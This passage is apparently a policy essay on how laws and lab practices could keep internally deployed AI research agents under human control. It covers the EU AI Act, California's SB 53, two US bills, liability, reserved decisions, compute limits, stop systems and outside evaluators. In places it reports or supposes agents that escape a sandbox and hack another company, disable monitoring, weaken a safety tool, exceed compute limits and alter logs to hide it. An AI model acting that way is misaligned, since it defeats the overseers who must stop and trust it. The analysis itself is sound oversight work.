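The US government can restrict a lab's models quickly. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department used its export control powers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

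The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the government imposed export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Claude models, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. It argued that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter that, by its own account, blocked the technique in more than 99% of tests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but only vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.

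The order restricted who could use the two models but didn't seek information about what Anthropic's agents were doing. By its terms, it didn't stop American staff from running agents on them. If the people who best understood a group of agents were foreign, such an order could remove them as supervisors while leaving the agents running.

A government restores oversight when it requires a lab to find out what its agents are doing, stops them if necessary, and then lets the lab direct them again under known rules. It takes over directing the agents when officials choose what the agents work on or use them for the government's own purposes. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, mentions the AI Kill Switch Act. The emergency powers in bills like this one might allow either, depending on how legislators write them. Important details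 include when the power expires, whether a court can review its use, and who sets the agents' goals afterwards.

There are serious arguments for letting a government take control from a lab. Voters can remove an elected government but not a lab's chief executive. Intelligence agencies are probably better than a company at keeping out foreign spies. A government could also make every lab in the country pause at once, so each would lose less ground to rivals by pausing, although labs abroad might keep going.

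The main argument against a government takeover of the labs is that a government already has an army and a police force. If it also had agents that could do the work of soldiers and officials, its leaders would depend on far fewer people who might refuse an illegal order. Secrecy could keep out investigators like those who examined the attack on Hugging Face, and the government would have less reason to publish embarrassing findings about its own project. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could disrupt democratic institutions by accumulating power undetected. They add that many of their concerns about internal deployment would remain if a government took over the labs.

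Taking over a lab also wouldn't show the government what the agents were doing. Officials would gain the right to stop tens of thousands of agents, but they would have the same unread transcripts and would depend on the lab's staff to explain them. If many of them resigned in protest, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, the government might understand the agents less well than the company had.

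The case for restoring oversight therefore seems stronger than the case for taking over decisions about what the agents work on. A government can require every lab to pause, or to admit inspectors, without choosing what any agent works on. Protecting a lab from foreign spies is harder to separate from directing its work, because an agency that guards a lab closely will learn a lot about the lab's AI agents and may come to influence how the lab uses them.

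## What do laws require of labs that run agents internally?

A government that wants to inspect or stop a lab's agents needs a law that covers agents the lab has never released. AI laws often borrow from product safety law, so many of their duties begin when a company offers a model to others. Some laws now also cover internal use, but they mostly require a lab to document how it assesses and manages risk, which it can do without knowing what its agents have recently done.

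### Does the EU's AI Act cover agents that never leave the lab?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't mention internal deployment. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) considers it an open question whether the Act applies to such deployment.

The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying a system "for own use". A lab that gives its engineers in Munich an internal research agent seems to fit this definition. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use an AI system under their own authority, and companies elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output. An American lab whose agents ran only in California might therefore come under the Act if its staff in Munich used the results.

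This argument is fairly strong for AI systems, but the Act's duties on the most capable AI mainly concern models. A model is roughly the file of weights, and a system is the model plus the software and tools that let it act. The duties on general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, and a lab could say it has never placed its internal model there. Pistillo's best reply relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's binding articles, which says that if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A research agent is a system of this kind, since a model can't run experiments without tools.

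But recital 97 also helps the lab. Under it, the duties on models shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This may be the lab's strongest argument, though Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. Much then depends on what counts as "essential". Agents that do a quarter of the research for the lab's next commercial model are arguably essential to that product, while agents that explore ideas with no product in view probably aren't. Guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces these duties, list some internal uses as examples of placing a model on the market, but the guidelines don't bind the courts.

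The Act also exempts AI that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This does not necessarily exempt every research agent, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, to suggest where the boundary lies. REACH has lighter rules for scientific research, which takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production as product research. By analogy, training a misaligned model to study it would be scientific, while getting more work out of the lab's chips would be product-oriented.

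The analogy is more helpful on purpose than on scale. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, but it is clearly not product research. A method that begins as pure science may end up in a product a few months later. Since the exemption covers systems "or" models, a lab might build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for that system. Pistillo leaves open whether this would work.

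Finally, the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a system before the company puts it into service. Suppose agents running on model A are training model B. Pistillo would apply this exemption to the work on B, but not to the use of A. The exemption is harder to apply if the lab tests A by letting it do real research for a month, because the lab could call this testing while its engineers already rely on the results.

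Pistillo adds that leaving out internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones. His case for coverage seems stronger than the case against it when staff in the EU use agents to build commercial models. However, a lab could greatly weaken his case by keeping the agents and their output away from its European offices.

### What the EU can demand, and what it can stop

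The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. They can follow the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that year, but Meta declined.

Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess. The Code's definition of loss of control covers people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, but not whether they know what it does. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories may go ahead with developing or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They largely set the criteria themselves, and the Code doesn't specify which research decisions people must make.

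Signatories must also give the Commission a report on each model they release. According to the requirements Pistillo quotes, the report must describe how the lab has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the lab plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. These requirements come close to making labs disclose how much of their research is done by agents, but a lab could probably comply with a few general sentences.

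The duties apply throughout a model's life, including development before release. Whether internal deployment counts therefore matters less for a model that the lab will release next month. The gap is widest for a model that the lab keeps internal for years.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also tell a lab to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market, but this power is of little use if the model isn't on the market. To stop internal agents, the Commission would have to rely on its power to request measures that reduce a serious systemic risk, and the lab could first dispute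 that the Act covers those agents.

The Act has a rule that resembles effective control, but it applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and interrupt it. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, exam marking and border control but not AI research, and most of these duties don't begin until December 2027.

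### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers labs' internal use of their models. It applies most strictly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

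A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model evading its developer's control.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the company decides most of what it promises in the framework. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because a lab that promises to have people approve every large experiment and then misses one may be in more legal trouble than a lab that never made the promise.

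SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and a company must report it as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. None of OpenAI's three main incidents in 2026 is known to have injured anyone, so a lab would have to report incidents like these mainly if they met the criteria for deception. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a lab's agents.

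New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits. An audit can establish whether a lab follows its own framework, but a lab whose framework lets agents choose experiments could pass without a person choosing any of them. California also enacted SB 813 in September 2026 to establish independent verification organisations, which assess a developer's safety measures.

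On 16 November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring labs to report how far they have automated their research. Pistillo and colleagues compare this with the automation levels that Anthropic already publishes voluntarily. The recommendation would bind labs only if legislators acted on it. Labs would then have to disclose how much of their research is led by agents, which none of the current laws clearly requires. That figure wouldn't show whether people could stop the agents in time.

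### The bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let federal officials stop a lab's agents. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a framework that covers every one of their most capable models and explains how they review risks when deciding whether to use a model internally. The bill counts any loss of control of such a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, but it doesn't define "loss of control".

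Companies would also have to pay for an annual outside audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed verification organisation as well. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this organisation could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

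The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of imminent risk. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This is the clearest power in any of these texts to stop agents that a lab has never released, but it depends on somebody noticing the danger first.

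The verifier would apply a permissive standard. The bill treats a model's risk as acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. On a simple reading, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits would be acceptable despite a 10% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, because the expected damage is $100 billion. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the bill might do little about agents that a government had taken over.

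U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would instead require companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. Of these texts, the bill comes closest to requiring effective control, but it covers only the ability to stop a model and doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure, but only after determining that an incident had occurred. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have to verify that the company had complied, for example through an inspection. Neither this bill nor the FRONTIER Act would let officials choose what the agents work on once the danger has passed.

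It isn't clear whether the Kill Switch Act covers a model that a lab has never released. A company falls under the bill if it operates a sufficiently expensive AI system, offers "such technology" to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. If "such technology" means that particular system, the bill doesn't cover an internal model. If offering other models to the public is enough to bring a company under the bill, the bill's duties might extend to the company's internal models too. Legislators could clarify this with a short amendment.

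The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than anything in SB 53, including any case in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Even an agent that briefly worked on the wrong project might qualify. However, the definition excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. One could reply that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a structured test, but the bill doesn't define where a test ends.

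A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day under the FRONTIER Act and up to $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act. If a month's pause would cost a lab $500 million, or about $17 million a day, a fine of $10 million a day for a single violation might not be enough to make it stop. But wilful violations of the FRONTIER Act would also be crimes, which an executive might take more seriously than a fine.

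The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. According to Trahan's summary, the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a separate power. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. California's proposal on automation would probably be at risk too.

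Neither bill had become law by November 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In August, Rep. George Whitesides introduced a third bipartisan bill, which aims to reduce the risk from self-improving AI systems by monitoring them.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". However, a company that falsely tells investors it has these controls could be liable for misleading them.

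### Who pays when an agent does harm

If an agent harms someone, the victim has to sue a person or company, since the agent isn't a legal person. The victim would usually claim negligence, and must show that the lab failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. For example, staff might have isolated a test badly or ignored an alarm. An employer is also generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. If an engineer carelessly gives an agent access to the wrong accounts, the lab may have to pay for her mistake even though the agent isn't an employee.

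California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A victim who sues still has to prove the rest of the case. Criminal liability is harder to establish, because hacking offences generally require intent or knowledge, and an agent may break into a computer without anyone at the lab intending it. The lab might therefore owe damages but not be criminally liable for something that would have been a crime if an employee had done it.

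These rules settle who pays and give labs a reason to be careful, but the incentive is too weak for the largest harms. Suppose a lab could spend $2 billion on better monitoring to remove a 1% chance of an accident that would cause $500 billion in damage. The monitoring would prevent $5 billion in expected damage, more than it costs. But if the lab has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $1 billion, so it saves money by skipping the monitoring. If victims could trace only half of such accidents to the lab, its expected loss would fall to $500 million.

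Liability also does nothing about harm that nobody outside the lab has suffered yet. If agents corrupted the tests of the next model, nobody could sue until that model hurt someone, perhaps years later. The victim would need records that only the lab holds, and the lab itself might not have understood them. A company may also be willing to pay for any harm its agents cause and still be unable to stop them.

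### One lab under each set of rules

Suppose an American lab with revenue of $20 billion lets agents choose and run experiments on a model it doesn't plan to release. The agents run on the same model. Engineers in San Francisco and Munich read a weekly summary. One week, the agents take more computing power than the lab allowed and alter the logs to hide it. Nobody is hurt, and an engineer finds out a month later. For the table, assume the lab is large enough for every rule to apply and has signed the EU's Code.

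| Rules | What the lab must assess | What it must report | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code, if they cover the model | Systemic risks, including loss of control | How it uses the model, but probably not this incident | The Commission might request it as a way to reduce risk |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Summaries of its assessments; the incident if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Nobody |
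| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Catastrophic risk, including before internal use | Catastrophic risk from internal use; the incident if it counts as loss of control or meets the test for deception | Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if passed and if it covers the model | Nothing specific, but it must be able to shut the model down | The incident, within 15 days of becoming aware of it | Secretary of Homeland Security |

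The same incident could thus require a report under one law and none under another. It wouldn't normally count as a serious incident in the EU, where the term refers to harm such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. In California, the lab would first decide whether the altered logs showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act would apply most clearly, because it expressly covers an AI system that conceals its actions from monitoring. Even so, the 15-day deadline would run only from when the lab became aware of the incident, so the month in which nobody noticed wouldn't count.

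None of the rules in the table would require a person to choose the experiments, approve them or read more than the weekly summary. The rules therefore don't create any reserved decisions, which are decisions a lab commits to leave to people however capable its agents become. It is also unclear which decisions labs reserve by choice. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering requiring people to approve certain decisions but hasn't said which ones. If the lab in this example promised in its SB 53 framework to leave a decision to people, it would have to do so, but it could amend the framework.

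### The case against stricter rules

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act share some of the concerns of people who oppose regulation. In a press release, the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill, praises it for avoiding "one-size-fits-all mandates" and for sparing smaller companies red tape. Rep. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, prefers uniform federal standards to different rules in fifty states. These are good reasons to exempt small companies and avoid duplicate reporting, but weaker reasons to exempt the largest labs. For a company that spends $10 billion on AI development over three years, paying $100 million a year for verification would add only about 3% to those costs.

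Delay could burden a lab more than fees. If agents propose 1,000 experiments a week and a person needs half an hour to review each, the lab would need about 13 full-time reviewers. At 100,000 experiments a week, it would need 1,250. Requiring human approval for every experiment would therefore slow research a great deal more than a rule about the few largest training runs, which would hardly slow it at all.

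Secrecy is another concern, as it was when Anthropic redacted METR's assessment. A government office that collects accounts of automated research from every lab would be an attractive target for spies. Both federal bills try to protect sensitive information. The FRONTIER Act lets companies redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, and the Kill Switch Act exempts their non-public reports from freedom of information requests. These rules protect the labs but make it hard for the public to judge whether officials are doing their job.

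Officials may also lack the expertise to use their powers well. The Australian agency that ran the hacked Medicare portal at first rated the breach low-impact. Officials who must decide within days would probably rely heavily on a verifier the lab pays. A mistaken order could do harm as well as cost money. For example, an order to stop all internal use of a model might also switch off the agents that monitor other agents.

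Suppose 2% of alarms are real, and officials stop the agents in 90% of real cases and 10% of false ones. About 84% of their orders would then be mistaken. If each order cost a lab $500 million, the average cost would be $58 million per alarm. The power to issue orders would still be worthwhile if each justified order prevented a $100 billion disaster, since the average saving would be $1.8 billion per alarm. But if each prevented only $2 billion in damage, the average saving would be $36 million, and it would be better not to give officials the power. The case for emergency orders is strongest for very large harms, and the FRONTIER Act roughly limits them to such harms. The Kill Switch Act would allow orders after much smaller incidents, though it requires them to be proportionate.

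A duty to report is easier to defend than a power to stop research, because a mistaken report does far less harm than a mistaken shutdown. A duty to have people approve certain decisions falls between the two. It need not be a large burden if it covers few decisions, but it would be much easier for an inspector to check that a manager had approved a training run than to check that she had understood it.

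## What measures could keep the agents under the lab's direction?

A manager can understand the training run she approves only if she has enough time and some evidence that doesn't come from the agents proposing it. Labs can arrange this without waiting for legislation, and some began to do so after the incidents of 2026. Even people who dislike restrictions on automated research may share the aim. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, warns against policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. But it also calls for people to control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", and supports laws for that purpose.

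### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, recommend four safeguards that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. A lab should have two of them in place by the time agents automate most of its research and engineering:

- its staff thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its AI systems and how it makes sure they are safe;
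- it can detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting a training run nobody authorised.

It should have the other two by the time agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities:

- it quickly tells its home government about catastrophic risks that emerge from its research, including risks from models it uses only internally;
- it can prevent outsiders, staff and its own agents from stealing its most important software.

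A lab reaches the first threshold when giving up its agents would cut its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. OpenAI may be close, since its staff valued the best coding agents at a median of 40% of their team's headcount. The second threshold is much higher. Agents would have to be able to develop, within about a year, AI systems that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do so with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues accept that labs may never reach this threshold, but estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare.

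To keep knowing what its agents do, a lab can require staff to understand the safety-critical details of the agents' work. Staff inspect the training data and the code of experiments, and let AI systems judge the safety evidence only if there is a compelling reason to trust them. This needn't be too slow if few changes are safety-critical. Suppose agents make 10,000 code changes a week, and 2% of them affect training data, rewards or safety tests. If each change takes an hour to understand, five full-time reviewers could cover that 2%, while covering everything would take 250. The method fails if a change that looks harmless affects a safety test indirectly, or if agents decide which changes count as safety-critical. Anthropic has warned that staff may accept code they don't fully understand, which suggests that labs don't yet meet this standard.

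Labs have made more progress on detecting misuse of computing power. OpenAI now requires central authorisation for its research jobs (described below). But Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

Informing the government takes little research time, but governments still learn little about automated research. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find no systematic reporting on how much research labs have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI's ideas improve models. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could continuously test internal models and interview technical staff. Toner and colleagues doubt, however, that new data would settle whether progress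 is about to accelerate, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

A lab can't switch off a stolen copy of an agent, so security against theft protects its ability to stop its agents. Clymer and colleagues expect that defending against the most capable attackers will take years and require far more than leading labs do now. No lab has publicly shown that it can keep such attackers out. Agents already have insider-level access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models, as Sarma and colleagues note, and this makes the lab harder to defend.

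### Decisions that people keep

A lab that can't review all its agents' work can still reserve a few decisions for people. This protects its ability to refuse a proposal before the consequences become hard to reverse. Pistillo and colleagues suggest several candidates, including:

- starting a costly training run or greatly scaling up an experiment;
- deploying a model, whether internally or to the public;
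- weakening the oversight of agents;
- shutting down agents or a training run;
- choosing which version of a model to develop further.

Shutdown needs different treatment from the others, because if only a senior manager may stop the agents, they keep running until someone reaches her. It seems better to let many people stop them, but to let only senior managers decide to ignore a serious alarm or restart the agents afterwards.

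Labs have publicly committed to little of this. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it is unclear which determinations must receive this further review. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI self-improvement as a possible source of severe harm. It requires safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" capability level, and also during development for those at the "Critical" level. These rules set conditions for going ahead, but they don't require that a person always make the decision. Anthropic still hasn't named the decisions it might reserve for people.

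Reserving a decision for a manager achieves little if she approves whatever the agents recommend. A lab could require her to write down what result would make her refuse before the agents submit their proposal. Someone who hadn't worked with the agents would then check the proposal's most important claims. The manager would record her reasons, and the software would not start the run without her approval. The independent check is important because, in Anthropic's experiment, most analysts who had stated a preference abandoned it when the agent disagreed.

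She may also need to ask which options the agents left out. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, the RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which AI determines the options people see, though it doesn't make the decision. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. Planting flawed proposals would show whether a low override rate reflects good proposals or careless managers.

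Time is the easiest of these to measure. A manager who has 40 hours a month for approvals can spend ten hours on each of four proposals, but one on each of forty. As research speeds up, the lab must therefore shorten the list of reserved decisions, appoint more managers or accept delays. It should also make somebody answerable for each decision. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* recommends following financial regulation, which requires firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they use. Naming a supervisor helps investigators afterwards, but it doesn't give the supervisor more time to consider each decision.

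Agents may also make reserved decisions without anyone's approval. The OpenAI agents that launched deployments without monitoring in effect weakened their own oversight, whether or not they meant to. A limit on single training runs could fail if many small runs add up to a large one, so the limit should apply to their total. Pistillo and colleagues want labs to report every case in which an agent makes a reserved decision.

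### Limits on what agents can use

Limits on agents' permissions protect the lab's ability to direct research, because agents can't get far with a project of their own without the resources for it. Pistillo and colleagues single out computing power, citing an estimate that even the world's most brilliant people would probably make less progress than a lab makes today if they had only a hundredth of its computing power.

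If training a successor takes 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 1.2 million chip-days, agents that may use 1,000 chips without asking would need more than three years to train one. If better methods cut the computing power required tenfold, the agents would need only four months. A lab therefore has to reduce the agents' computing budget as its methods improve. The budget also does little to prevent agents from modifying an existing model, which can take far less computing power than training a new one.

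Access that expires would have helped the engineer who gave her agents a cluster on Monday and forgot about them. If their access had expired on Tuesday evening, they would have had to stop unless somebody renewed it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reduced standing privileges, meaning access an account keeps whether or not it currently needs it. But each expiry interrupts the work, and if there are hundreds of renewals a day, people will probably approve them without looking.

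OpenAI also trains its most capable models in a sandbox, inside a virtual machine that separates them from the underlying computer, on a cluster without live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of this setup. The limits are looser once OpenAI deploys a model internally for practical work. Employees can then give it broader access, including to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure.

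Agents that build a model shouldn't also evaluate it, because misalignment could then persist through several generations of models. A lab can separate the two roles by giving the evaluating agents their own accounts, hiding the tests from the agents that build the model, and sending the results directly to people. The two groups should preferably run on different models, which are less likely to miss the same problems. Separation duplicates some work, and the evaluators may be less capable if the lab has to use an older model for them. There is still little evidence for separation, though it includes the misaligned model that weakened a safety tool in Anthropic's experiment.

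A lab needn't restrict every agent equally. Pistillo and colleagues report that Sarma and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as one factor in determining how much oversight it needs. Pistillo and colleagues also count the agent's permissions. The table shows one way to combine autonomy and permissions, using illustrative entries that don't come from either paper.

| | Few permissions, such as small experiments on one dataset | Many permissions, such as access to training code and large clusters |
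|---|---|---|
| People direct the work closely (AL3) | Check a sample of finished work | Check important changes before they take effect |
| Agents lead and people supervise (AL4) | Check results and a larger sample of the work | Expiring access, separate evaluators and reserved decisions |
| Agents work without people (AL5) | Only if software can reliably verify the result | Not until there is strong evidence that the agents are aligned |

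This arrangement fails if nobody notices an agent moving from one box to another. An engineer who gets used to good results may stop directing her agents closely, so their autonomy rises even though their permissions stay the same. The lab would have to rate the work again from time to time, preferably using people rather than agents.

### Stopping the agents

People can't read most of what agents do, so a lab needs automated monitoring to alert them to problems and a reliable way to stop the right agents. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November 2026. Each research job has its own identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If somebody has stopped the job, the software produces no more output for it.

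A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. It doesn't depend on the individual job's code, which researchers change often and agents may have written. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that a monitoring model can also order a stop, and that OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside the system.

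These features would have helped in September, when the automatic stop failed and staff had to end the run by hand. But the lab still has to decide to stop. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI had announced a rule for such decisions a month earlier. OpenAI aims to alert people within 30 minutes of a concern, and they then have half an hour to dismiss an urgent alert or pause the work. Staff who are unsure should therefore stop the agents, which they failed to do in September.

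If everyone follows the rule, it can take about an hour to stop the agents, and the 35 seconds hardly matter. In that hour, 1,000 agents can do about as much work as one person does in half a year. An hour might have been fast enough in July. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack with its new safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The safeguards raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but the people who improved the safeguards already knew about the attack. A replay also can't show what agents would have done differently or whether staff would have acted on the alert.

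Control Room stops a model from producing output, but a program that an agent has already started could presumably keep running. It also cannot stop copies of the model on somebody else's computers. A realistic drill would therefore require staff to find and shut down everything a group of agents had started, including programs and accounts. OpenAI's sandbox tests are a kind of rehearsal for escapes, but no lab appears to have published the results of an unannounced drill for its staff.

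A lab will be reluctant to stop agents that it can't do without. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so switching off every agent could also switch off its defences. In August, OpenAI paused some work, including research on safety and alignment, and then gave that research priority when it moved work to more secure systems. A lab could keep a few older models on separate machines for essential work, but it would have to protect them too.

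*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could return decisions to people, and maintain the expertise to do so. A lab could practise by running one project in 20 without agents. If agents make the other projects ten times faster, this would reduce the lab's total output by about 4.5%. That seems a small loss for keeping staff who can still do the work and who may notice when an agent does it badly. The practice would help the lab replace its agents if necessary, but 5% of projects may not be enough to maintain everyone's skills.

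### Letting outsiders check

After the September incident, OpenAI proposed a safety case for training new models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in its setting. For a training run, the lab would explain, with evidence, what the model might be able to do and why its safeguards would prevent serious harm. Someone else would look for gaps before the training could continue. This protects a lab's ability to refuse a run, because the people who want it have to justify it.

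thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure that the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. By November, the company required an approved safety case for every research job involving agents. It says the new requirements slow down its releases. A company that runs thousands of such jobs will be tempted to approve similar cases in bulk, or to have agents write them. The argument may also rest on tests that a misaligned model can pass, in which case a careful reviewer could approve it and still be wrong.

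An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the lab, with access to its records and staff. They can notice changes that a report might never mention, such as the lab altering a test or switching off a safeguard. Their work helps keep both the lab and the public informed, and takes up little research time apart from meetings. Labs had begun trying this by late 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, and OpenAI had agreed to host six researchers from Apollo.

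Access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that the check was dropped partway through the assessment. A lab can also end a voluntary arrangement or redact the findings. Pistillo and colleagues therefore doubt that such arrangements will be enough in the long run. They work for Apollo, which might gain from mandatory checks, but the redactions in METR's assessment support their point.

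An independent audit usually happens at longer intervals and compares a lab's practice with a standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants voluntary commitments to develop into widely mandated standards, possibly with outside auditors. A weak standard would limit what an audit can achieve, and the labs have an obvious interest in writing one that they already meet.

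On about 1 December, OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Labs would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a limit, and for the first limit the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. If the limits applied to everyone, a careful lab would fall less far behind its competitors by waiting. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, but Pachocki concedes that this measure is difficult to compare between labs, and outsiders can't verify the company's figures.

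Staff often learn of problems before auditors do. Some OpenAI employees knew about the agents' message board for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A useful reporting channel would let an employee go to the lab's board of directors, an embedded evaluator or a government office without asking her manager, and would protect her from dismissal for an honest report. It would slow research by almost nothing. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. But an employee may not know whether the information she wants to report is protected or a trade secret, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make her more cautious.

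### Agents that want to do the right thing

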